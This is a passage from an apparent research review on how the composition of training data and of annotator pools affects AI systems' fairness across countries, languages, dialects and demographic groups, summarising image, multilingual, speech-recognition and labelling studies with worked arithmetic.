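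Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion different pairs made no significant difference on standard Western tests but significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. Most of the improvement came from a task in which the model sees ten pictures from each place and then predicts where new ones come from. On Dollar Street, the largest model's accuracy at this task rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Its accuracy at naming the objects rose by only 1.2 points, and the medium-sized model's fell by 0.9 points. The extra data helped the models tell countries apart but did little to help them recognise household objects.

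The gap in object-naming accuracy between the richest and poorest homes hardly changed in the two larger models.

| Model size | Gap with 1 billion pairs (points) | With 10 billion | With 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the largest dataset reduces disparities. The gap between regions on GeoDE was smallest with 100 billion pairs at every model size, but the table gives little support for their conclusion on income. This is not surprising, because a random sample ten times as large still has the same small share of pictures from poorer homes. Changing the shares helped more than enlarging the dataset. When the researchers repeated pairs in seven scarce languages until each made up 1% of the training data, results improved for those languages and on the tests of cultural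 diversity.

Developers also use quality filters to discard image-caption pairs that seem poorly matched. Wang and colleagues compared a random set of 5 billion English pairs with two filtered sets of the same size. They filtered one set with CLIP and the other with a classifier trained on unfiltered web data.

| Test | Random pairs (%) | CLIP filter (%) | Other filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
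| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Guessing the country, GeoDE | 31.2 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| Dollar Street, poorest homes | 33.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Dollar Street, richest homes | 65.7 | 62.2 | 67.3 |

Both filters removed a lot of information about places, but their effect on household objects was less consistent. The CLIP filter lowered accuracy more for the richest homes than for the poorest, so the income gap narrowed although neither group gained. The other filter slightly raised accuracy for both. A filter can therefore damage a model's knowledge of landmarks without making it worse at recognizing objects from poor homes, and a single score for "cultural diversity" would not show this difference.

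The random set and the CLIP-filtered set were both in English, so comparing them does not show what CLIP would discard from the rest of the web. Pouget and colleagues ran a related check using a filter trained on worldwide data. After the filter removed about 60% of the pairs, the translated worldwide set still gave better results on Dollar Street than the English set (48.3% versus 46.1%).

It is less clear whether these benefits carry over to models that write answers about pictures. Wang and colleagues built their image networks into PaliGemma, one such model, and found that the larger datasets did not consistently improve its performance across its usual tasks.

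### Image generators

When a user names only an object and a country, the object's appearance depends on the image generator. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 160,000 pictures from four open generators, FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They requested ten kinds of object in 16 countries, with prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria". A vision-language model rated each picture from 1 to 5 for the wealth it showed and for the condition of the object.

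Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.3 for wealth, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.5. Across the generators, 77% of the cars pictured in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those pictured in the United States were on paved roads. The automatic wealth ratings correlated well (0.76) with ratings by people from the countries shown, but the researchers could not find raters for Nigeria or Turkey.

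Average incomes in these countries do differ, so a difference in average ratings is not enough to show that the pictures are wrong. The lack of variety within each country is stronger evidence. To measure it, the researchers listed the k possible answers to a question, such as what a house is made of, and calculated

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (k − 1),

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The score is 0 if every picture gives the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. If half the houses are brick and half are stone, and the list has five materials, the score is 0.25.

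The generated objects averaged 0.44 for variety of appearance and 0.34 for condition, compared with 0.60 and 0.61 for real photographs from GeoDE. The oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, produced the most varied objects (0.51), and the newest Stable Diffusion version produced the least varied (0.40). FLUX.1 made almost everything look new and well kept, whatever the country. Its images no longer give an impression of poverty, but they are no more accurate for countries where many people's belongings are old.

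*GeoDiv* compares finished generators and does not vary their training data. The narrow range might come from training on too few pictures from Nigeria, or it might come from favoring polished images in the later stages of development. If favoring polished images is the cause, adding Nigerian photographs would not restore the variety.

### What a country label leaves out

The largest model in the 100-billion-pair study had a 2.7-point gap between its best and worst regions on GeoDE and a 32.1-point gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street. The two tests are not equally hard, and faulty labels probably widen the Dollar Street gap. Still, a developer who compared only regions would have thought the model worked almost equally well for everyone.

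GeoDE's regions are coarse. Most of its African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and it has no region for South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live. Contributors needed a phone that could run the app, which excluded many of the poorest households, and the dataset does not record income. A team could therefore fill its African quota entirely from well-off homes in Lagos and Cairo. Country labels would not prevent this, because they do not distinguish a city flat with a gas cooker from a village house where people cook on charcoal.

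A dataset's list of object labels also limits what a model can learn from it. Nwatu and colleagues searched the label lists of seven well-known datasets for the 100 rarest objects they had identified in Dollar Street, such as the calabash. Open Images had 61 of them, ImageNet had eight, and GeoDE had none. Collecting more GeoDE photographs from Africa with the same label list would therefore not add any images labeled as calabashes.

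Recording household income is a partial answer, but it takes work. According to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022), Dollar Street's photographers asked each household what it earned, what it spent on food and what food it grew for itself. The team also used other evidence, such as typical pay for the person's job and the household's assets. The income figures are estimates, and random errors in them would tend to make the gap between income groups look smaller than it is. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) keeps household income separate from the World Bank's classification of countries, so that a rich family in a poor country does not count as poor.

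Dividing the data by both country and income leaves very few pictures in each group. The current Dollar Street has 38,479 pictures from 63 countries, and *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports that the number per country ranges from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India. Four income bands in each country would make 252 groups, with about 150 pictures each even if the pictures were spread evenly. Since the collection covers roughly 290 kinds of object and scene, each group would have about one picture for every two kinds.

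## Experiments with languages, dialects and accents

The amount of online text varies even more between languages than the number of photographs does between countries. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) report in *UniMax* that mC4, a public collection of web pages in about 100 languages, has 9.7 trillion characters of English, over 92,000 times as much as it has of Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak. Gathering more Yoruba text is slow, so developers usually start by changing how often a model trains on the text they already have.

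### How often a model sees each language

If the builders of a multilingual language model draw training text at random from the whole collection, each language's share of training equals its share of the collection, and languages with little text hardly appear. If they give every language an equal share, the model trains on the same text from the smallest languages many times. The usual compromise is to make a language's share proportional to n^a, where n is its amount of text and a is between 0 and 1.

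Suppose one language has 1,000 million words and another has 1 million, and a is 0.3. Since 1,000^0.3 is about 7.9 and 1^0.3 is 1, the small language gets 1/(7.9 + 1), or about 11% of training, instead of 0.1%. Over a training run as long as the whole collection (1,001 million words), the model trains on about 112 million words of the small language, so it goes through the same 1 million words about 112 times.

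| Exponent a | Small language's share of training | Times the model sees its text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural proportions) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 |
| 0 (equal shares) | 50% | 500 |

Well-known multilingual models have used values from 0.3 to 0.7. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared several values for XLM-R, a model of 100 languages. Higher values helped English and French, lower ones helped Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 gave the best overall result. But XLM-R actually used 0.7, according to *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022). In the example above, a team that copied the published value of 0.3 would repeat the small language's data 112 times instead of eight.

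### Limits on repetition

A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text in that language. It also becomes more likely to reproduce private information, and the repeats use computing time that could have gone to fresh text. With the settings of mT5, a widely used model with an exponent of 0.3, text in the smallest languages repeats more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues found that the damage grew with model size. Under those proportions, the smallest of their three models showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, while the largest, with 13 billion parameters, clearly overfitted. The smallest model also overfitted when they trained it for longer.

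Their method, UniMax, divides the training budget among languages as evenly as possible without exceeding a fixed number of passes through any language's text. Suppose the budget is 900 million words, the cap is four passes, and three languages have 10 million, 100 million and 10,000 million words. The method starts with the smallest language. An equal share would be 300 million words, but four passes supply only 40 million, so it gets that amount. That leaves 860 million for the other two languages, or 430 million each. The second language can supply only 400 million, so the largest gets the remaining 460 million.

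Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with natural proportions and with an exponent of 0.3, using questions that native speakers had written in nine languages. UniMax had the best average at all three model sizes. In a longer run with the smallest model, it scored 83.1, against 82.8 for the exponent and 81.2 for natural proportions. The 0.3-point lead over the exponent is weak evidence, because raising the cap from one pass to five changed the score by 0.7 points in a separate test. The evidence that English lost little is clearer. English made up 47.7% of training under natural proportions and about 1% under UniMax, but the English scores of the largest models differed by only about 1%. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a balancing strategy inspired by this work.

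Capping the number of passes over a language's data prevents overfitting, but a scarce language still makes up little of the training data. In the two-language example, a cap of four passes would cut the small language's share from 11% to 0.4%.

The best cap may be higher than four. That figure comes from experiments in which all the training data repeated. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on scarce text mixed with plentiful text. In many runs the scarce text was German, which they had limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the plentiful text was English. The best number of passes through the German text reached 15 to 20 in longer runs, probably because the fresh English kept the model from settling into memorisation. They describe the value of r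 passes through D tokens as

effective text = D × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c))],

where c sets how quickly repeats lose value. If c were 10, for example, 20 passes would be worth about 9.5 passes' worth of fresh text, and 112 passes would be worth 11. Nearly all the benefit would come from the first few dozen passes.

The best number of passes fell as the models grew, and the largest had only 805 million parameters, so today's much larger models may tolerate less repetition. The researchers also created the scarcity of German text themselves by restricting it. When a language really does have little text, that text is often of worse quality, and repeating it repeats its errors.

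### What each added language costs

Training a model on several languages can help it with each of them, because they share names, borrowed words and facts about the world. But the languages also compete for the model's limited capacity. Conneau and colleagues measured both effects by testing how well models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised accuracy, especially for the languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for all of them, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this "the curse of multilinguality". Making the model wider removed the loss for 30 languages but not for 100.

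That experiment kept the model's size fixed, so it could not show how much extra capacity would compensate. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted each language's loss with

loss = floor + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. The positive exponent on K in the second term means that more languages need a larger model. The negative exponent in the third means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it learns from the others.

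By this formula, a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text to keep the loss unchanged. Each language then needs about 32% less text than before. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it rises about 3.8-fold. The reduction in text per language, which comes from transfer between languages, almost exactly offsets the extra computation the larger model requires. The calculation assumes equal text for every language and ignores repetition, which is unrealistic for the small languages that a developer would be adding.

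It is harder to predict which languages help each other. Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal parts of two languages and measured how much training each needed to match a model trained on one language alone. A score of zero means the pair needed twice as much, so the second language neither helped nor hindered. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But whether one language helped another did not predict whether the second helped the first, and Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, so a single pair's score is only a rough guide.

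*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, by Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict this work. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, with English always supplying 40% of the text. When the other languages were sampled in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they were sampled with an exponent of 0.3, it rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

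Differences in sampling probably explain most of the disagreement. In natural proportions, the extra 375 languages add very little text, so they hardly compete with the others, but the model also learns little of them. ATLAS gave every language an equal share, which makes the competition much stronger. Foroutan and colleagues blame limited capacity and the poor quality of text in the smallest languages, not the number of languages. In another experiment, they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English. English could reach 60% of the total without harming the rest, so the amount of text in a language matters more than its percentage. Introducing the languages in stages made no difference to the final results for languages other than English.

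A newer design, the mixture-of-experts model, can add capacity without much extra computation per word because it has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how far this helps by comparing models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200. They measured the loss on the same 12 languages after the models had trained on the same amount of text in each.

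| Number of experts | Increase in loss from adding 188 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

With 32 experts the penalty was 83% smaller. Repeating one version of the comparison with different random starting points gave reductions of 66% to 84%. The extra experts still take up memory, and on some reasoning tests they helped the 200-language models less than the 12-language ones.

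Their most important result for fairness is that a developer who watches only the average loss can miss that most languages are worse off. When they expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, it took 1.92 times the computation to return the average loss on the original 50 to its old level, and 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before. A configuration that left none of them worse off used 2.32 times the computation.

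Interference seems milder in the later stage of training, when language models are trained on instructions and tasks. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding languages at this stage generally helped or did no harm, and that languages with little data gained the most. The one clear exception was the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) on a single task.

### Mislabelled text and filtered dialects

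All these calculations assume that n, the amount of text in a language, is accurate. *Quality at a Glance*, an audit by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), shows that it can be far too high. Volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five large web datasets. At least 15 collections had no usable text at all. In one of the five datasets, fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable in 44 of the 65 languages checked. Common faults were text in the wrong language, bad translations, and strings that were not language.

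In mC4, 93% of the sampled sentences were acceptable when the auditors weighted languages by size, but only 72% when they weighted all languages equally. The auditors deliberately included the smallest collections, so neither figure describes a typical language, but the difference shows that the faults are concentrated in small languages.

Upsampling makes the problem of mislabelled and junk text worse. Only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in a version of mC4 were well-formed Marathi. If the same were true of the small language in the earlier example, only about 4.5% of training would be real text in that language, rather than 11%, and the model would also be trained 112 times on the junk and the text from other languages mislabelled as that language.

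Stricter filtering can remove far more text from some languages than from others. To clean mC4, Chung and colleagues kept only documents whose language the software had identified with at least 95% confidence. This removed 6.1% of all documents but 86% of those labelled Welsh and 85% of those labelled Sindhi. Some of the removed documents were mislabelled, but the software also assigns lower confidence to languages that are rarer in its training data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) therefore set a separate threshold for each language in *FineWeb2*, a collection covering more than 1,000 languages. They trained test models on data filtered at different thresholds and found that thresholds above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian, and about 0.3 for Swahili. The Swahili threshold still removed almost 65% of the data labelled as Swahili.

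Filters can also remove a dialect from a language that has plenty of text. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, used by many but not all African Americans. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English training collections and found it in as few as 0.007% of documents. The C4 collection is available with and without a filter that drops pages containing words from a block list. The published counts imply that this filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that software had classified as African American Language. Most of the 16 other filters the researchers tested were also more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language.

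The software that found these documents was unreliable. Three annotators who speak the variety saw its features in only 45% of the texts that the software rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, and in 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The true amount is therefore probably even smaller than the counts suggest, and the 37% is rough. Some of the texts that do contain the variety are song lyrics, which don't show well how people talk to a chatbot.

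Loosening a quality filter can work better than repeating the text that passes a strict one. When Sedova and colleagues trained on English web pages, a set from the top 10% for quality, excluding the top 1%, gave a lower loss (2.33) than the top 1% alone repeated many times (2.80). They did not study dialects, but the result weakens the usual argument for strict filters, at least where good text is scarce.

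### Text by speakers and text by machines

A team that cannot find enough text in a language can pay or persuade people to write it, or translate English text by machine. Aya, a project led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, used both volunteers and machine translation. By 2024, volunteers had written or edited about 204,000 questions and answers in 65 languages. The project's wider collection, which includes these, has 513 million examples in 114 languages, mostly made by machine translation and by fitting existing datasets into templates.

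The difference in scale explains why developers use translation, and it can work well. In the image experiments, translated captions did better than untranslated ones. But a translated question keeps its original subject. A Yoruba version of a question about American tax forms teaches the model some Yoruba, but little about what Yoruba speakers are likely to ask. Translation software is also weakest in the languages that most need the data. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) says that Google chose human translations for the lower-resource languages it added to its translation models, though this was a design decision and not a test of which source works better. Aya's model learned from both kinds of text, so its results do not show which works better either.

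### Speech recognition

Speech recognition needs recordings with transcripts, which are much scarcer than text. Older recognisers used these recordings only to learn the sounds of a language, and learned its vocabulary from other sources. Newer ones learn everything from transcribed speech, and *Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (2019) suggests that this makes them more sensitive to imbalance between languages. The paper uses a remedy similar to the exponent rule, with an adjustable setting for how often to repeat data from languages that have less of it.

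In the best-known audit, which looked at differences within English, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was about as large on identical short phrases spoken by both groups, so unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary cannot be the main cause. The researchers concluded that the systems were worse at recognising the sounds of Black Americans' speech, probably because the training data included too little of it.

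As with the face-analysis audits, outsiders could not check the companies' training data. The white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in North Carolina, Washington and upstate New York, so region and recording conditions may account for part of the gap.

A retraining experiment at Google, published by Garg and colleagues in 2023, gives more direct evidence. They had very few suitable recordings of African American English, so they trained software to detect the dialect and combined its predictions with rough location data to pick recordings from a large store of untranscribed voice queries. Fine-tuning the speech recogniser on these recordings reduced the gap in word error rate between African American English and mainstream American English by 38.5%, without making recognition of mainstream speech less accurate. If the method had the same effect on the 16-point gap in the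 2020 audit, about 10 points would remain.

This suggests that a shortage of data causes much of the problem, and that finding the right recordings in an existing collection can be enough to reduce it. But dialect-detection software will mostly find speakers who resemble those in its training data, so people with milder or less familiar accents may benefit less.

Other projects have recorded new speech. AfriSpeech-200, released in 2023, has 200 hours of English speech, much of it medical, from 2,463 speakers with 120 African accents. African Next Voices recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by 2025. Google's WAXAL, from early 2026, covers more than 20 African languages and includes about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech.

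Language coverage has grown even faster than these collections. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which recognises speech in more than 1,600 languages. For 78% of those languages, it gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong. Having any recogniser is a large gain for people whose language had none, but a single error rate for each language can hide gaps between its speakers, like the one the 2020 audit found in English.

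### What a language label leaves out

The exponent rule balances whatever units a dataset's builders choose, which are nearly always languages. African American Language gets no boost from it because it counts as English. If C4's builders treated it as a separate language and used an exponent of 0.3, its share of documents would rise from less than 0.1% to about 10%. Training would repeat each of those documents more than 130 times, including the song lyrics and lists of musicians. Labeling such a scarce dialect separately is therefore useful only if someone also collects better text in it.

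Chung and colleagues also ask whether to balance training data by language at all. Giving each language an equal share of the data favours people whose language has few speakers, while weighting each speaker equally would give Hindi more data than Icelandic. Neither method separates the speech of a city's professionals from that of its market traders, because both may have the same language label.

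Many people also mix languages in one sentence, or write their language in an alphabet other than its usual one. *PashtoCorp* (2026) assembled 1.25 billion words of Pashto, about 23 times as many as a widely used earlier collection. It deliberately excluded mixed-language text by dropping every document in which fewer than 70% of the words were in Pashto script. This rule would also remove Pashto typed in Latin letters, which is common on phones. A model trained on the collection may therefore do well on news articles but badly on text messages.

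The tests have similar gaps. The XLM-R accuracy figures come from English sentences that translators put into other languages, so the figures do not measure whether the model understood local topics or slang. Penedo and colleagues looked for tests in nine languages and found that many were machine translations, some with English words left in. They judged 84 of the 197 candidates informative enough to use. The nine languages include Chinese, French and Russian, and they had no tests for many of the other languages in FineWeb2.

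## Studies of who does the labelling

Most of the experiments so far changed which examples a model trained on and assumed the labels were correct. That is reasonable for a picture of a bicycle, because nearly everyone would label it the same way. But whether a comment is offensive, a chatbot's reply is safe or an answer is helpful depends partly on who is judging. A set of comments can therefore mention every group in a society and still have labels that reflect the views of only one.

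Annotators' backgrounds can matter for factual tasks too. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, people highlighted the answer to a question in a short passage. Those with a graduate degree scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than those who had only finished high school, and people in their early fifties scored about 12 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. These are differences in how often people make mistakes, which a builder can reduce by asking more people or checking against the right answer. Checking isn't possible when people judge whether a joke is offensive, because there is no right answer.

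### Differences between groups and within them

In another POPQUORN task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). With other characteristics held constant, Black annotators' ratings averaged 0.29 points higher than White annotators', and those of people aged 60 to 64 averaged 0.31 points higher than those of people aged 18 to 25. Ratings hardly differed by gender or education. But when 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, graduates' ratings were about 0.14 points lower than those of people with only a high school education. A pool of annotators balanced on the attributes that affect ratings in one task may therefore be unbalanced on those that affect ratings in another.

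The largest of these gaps is about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and individuals disagreed by far more. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness.

Google's DICES dataset allows a closer look because many people rated the same items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller set, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of the 104 who seemed to have rated carefully. For the larger set, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

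*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that some conversations divided raters along racial lines. In one, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The history of lynching makes the gap easy to understand. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with only 23 Black and 25 White raters, a few of the 350 conversations would show a gap that wide by chance.

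Across both sets, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race alone or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. For example, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. The Indigenous raters seemed especially sensitive to severity, though there were only ten of them, too few to represent all Indigenous Americans. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for harmless conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters.

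In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) compared how well members of a group agree with one another and how well they agree with everyone else. If a group has a shared view of its own, agreement within the group should be clearly higher. They used the smaller DICES set and a set of 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people from eight world regions had rated for offensiveness.

| Task | Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
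|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | Women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Chatbot safety | Black raters | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| Chatbot safety | White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| Chatbot safety | White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Chatbot safety | Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |
| Offensive comments | Women | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| Offensive comments | North Americans | 0.143 | 0.110 |
| Offensive comments | Sub-Saharan Africans | 0.142 | 0.104 |

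White raters agreed slightly less with one another than with everyone else, as did women judging chatbot safety. White men were the most distinctive group in the safety task because they favoured "safe" by nearly three to one. Only two of the safety results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The regional differences in the second task are better established, but agreement within even the most cohesive regions was only about 0.14, so one or two people cannot reliably represent the views of their region.

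### Whose views existing labels match

A team that downloads a labelled dataset usually knows little about who labelled it. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, tried to work this out by having new people label some of the same items. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, who took part to see how their answers compared with other people's. The volunteers judged 300 everyday actions from a dataset on social norms and 300 statements from a hate speech dataset. For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated the averages with the original labels.

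On social norms, the correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.45 for people from Latin America. Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets match Western, White, college-educated and younger people best. Group size complicates the comparison, because averaging many ratings reduces noise, and noise lowers a correlation. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings, about 28 per item, while Latin America supplied 281, fewer than one per item.

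POPQUORN has the same difficulty. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original offensiveness scores, while those of Black and Asian annotators correlated at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that most of the original annotators were probably White. But in a representative US sample with nine ratings per comment, roughly six would come from White people and one from a Black person. Individuals agreed so little that, by the standard formula for averaging noisy ratings, a group with one rating per comment would have a correlation of about 0.42 even if its members thought exactly as White annotators do. The correlations are therefore almost no evidence of whose views the scores reflect. This problem does not affect the 0.29-point difference in average ratings.

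Some of the *NLPositionality* results hold up better. People whose native language is not English supplied about seven ratings per item on social norms, enough that noise would lower the correlation only from 0.76 to about 0.70. The measured correlation was 0.62, lower than noise alone would explain. Other results do not fit a simple Western pattern. People from China, Japan and other countries in the study's "Confucian" group matched the social norms labels almost as well as people from English-speaking countries (0.75), with far fewer ratings. Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, matched White volunteers' judgements of hate speech less well than those of any other ethnic group.

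### How to combine the votes

Recruiting a more varied pool of annotators may not change any labels. Suppose that 20% of annotators belong to a group whose members flag a certain comment as offensive 70% of the time, and that everyone else flags it 20% of the time. Overall, 30% of annotators flag the comment (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%), so a majority vote labels it "not offensive". If the group made up half the pool, 45% would flag it and the label would stay the same. The group would have to exceed 60% of the pool to change the label.

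That holds for a large pool, but most annotation projects ask only three to five people about each item, according to Aroyo and colleagues, and a panel that small could give the comment either label. With five annotators drawn at random, a majority would flag the comment 16% of the time from the first pool and 41% of the time from the second. The more varied pool therefore changes some labels, but which of many similar comments are labelled "offensive" is mostly a matter of chance.

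Diversity has a more reliable effect when the builder also changes how the votes are combined.

| Rule | Result if the group is 20% of the pool | Result if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| Keep the proportion of votes | 30% offensive | 45% offensive |
| Give each group equal weight | 45% offensive | 45% offensive |
| Flag if most of any group would flag | Offensive | Offensive |

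Keeping the proportion means training the model to predict the share of people who would object, here 30% or 45%, instead of a yes or no. Whoever runs the product then chooses a cut-off. At 40%, the comment stays up under the first pool and comes down under the second, so the make-up of the pool now affects the outcome.

Weighting can correct a pool that does not match the population. If the group makes up 20% of the population but only 5% of the annotators, the pooled rate is 22.5%, and weighting the votes by population share restores it to 30%. As with reweighting of training examples, a few people then represent many. Someone must also decide whose opinion should count for more. For a slur against a particular group, there is a good case for giving extra weight to the people it targets.

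The last rule protects a minority best but needs many annotators from each group. If only three people from the group in the example rate the comment, there is a 22% chance that most of them will not flag it. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a builder has ten groups of three annotators, and each annotator has a 20% chance of flagging a harmless comment, there is about a two-thirds chance that a majority of at least one group will flag it.

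Labels can also come from experts instead of a crowd majority. In the smaller DICES set, the label from Google's safety specialists differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The specialists rated 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd rated safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. The specialists write the rules for such ratings, so they may have applied a policy where the crowd gave an opinion.

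### Whether a person's group predicts their judgement

Asking dozens of people to label every comment is expensive, so some researchers train models to predict how particular people would label it. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) describes two designs. Davani and colleagues gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared language model. In Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning", the user chooses the make-up of a jury and the software combines its members' predicted labels.

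Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding an annotator's gender, age, education or sexual orientation improves the first design. They used 111,780 judgements of toxic comments by 5,002 people and added a layer to the model for each group. As a control, they trained the same model with people shuffled into random groups. For women, the score out of 100 was 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups. No difference for any group was statistically significant. The paper's title refers to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

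This model had already learned from about 22 ratings by each person, which may have included all the information that a group label could add. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a harder test with a newer language model. They combined five datasets on the offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, safety and sentiment of text, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. They gave the model the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the annotator's identification number.

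When the same labellers appeared in the training and test data, demographic details improved the model's predictions, but identification numbers improved them much more. Adding the details to the numbers brought no further gain. For labellers who were not in the training data, the details made almost no difference. The researchers also found that the gain from demographic details came mainly from labellers whose combination of details was unique in the test data, and was small or absent for those who shared a profile with many others. The model had apparently used a combination such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44, a woman, a college degree" to identify one person, and had learned little about Hispanic women in their forties as a group.

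These five datasets include POPQUORN and the smaller DICES set, in which other researchers had found group differences. The findings are compatible, because a difference of 0.3 points between group averages can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of one point within each of two equally sized groups, that difference accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings.

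The dispute is unresolved, and Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that results differ between studies. Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographic details did improve predictions, while annotators' identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone, possibly because a number helps only when the model has been trained on enough ratings from that person. The subject of the text probably matters too. Group effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments, and both Orlikowski experiments covered much broader material.

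Dataset builders have reason to recruit annotators widely, since the surveys show that average labels differ between demographic groups on some tasks. The prediction experiments are a reason not to save money by telling a language model to answer as a 40-year-old Black woman would. They also suggest recording each annotator's individual votes, which are more informative than their demographic profile.

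### Worldwide preferences for chatbots

Developers use similar judgements to train chatbots. Annotators compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Their tastes can therefore affect every later conversation.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records preferences about chatbot replies from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through a crowdwork site. The researchers took 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere so that the countries with the most crowdworkers would not dominate. Participants described their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots, often about controversial subjects, and scored the replies. Everyone had to speak English, and the sample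 still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

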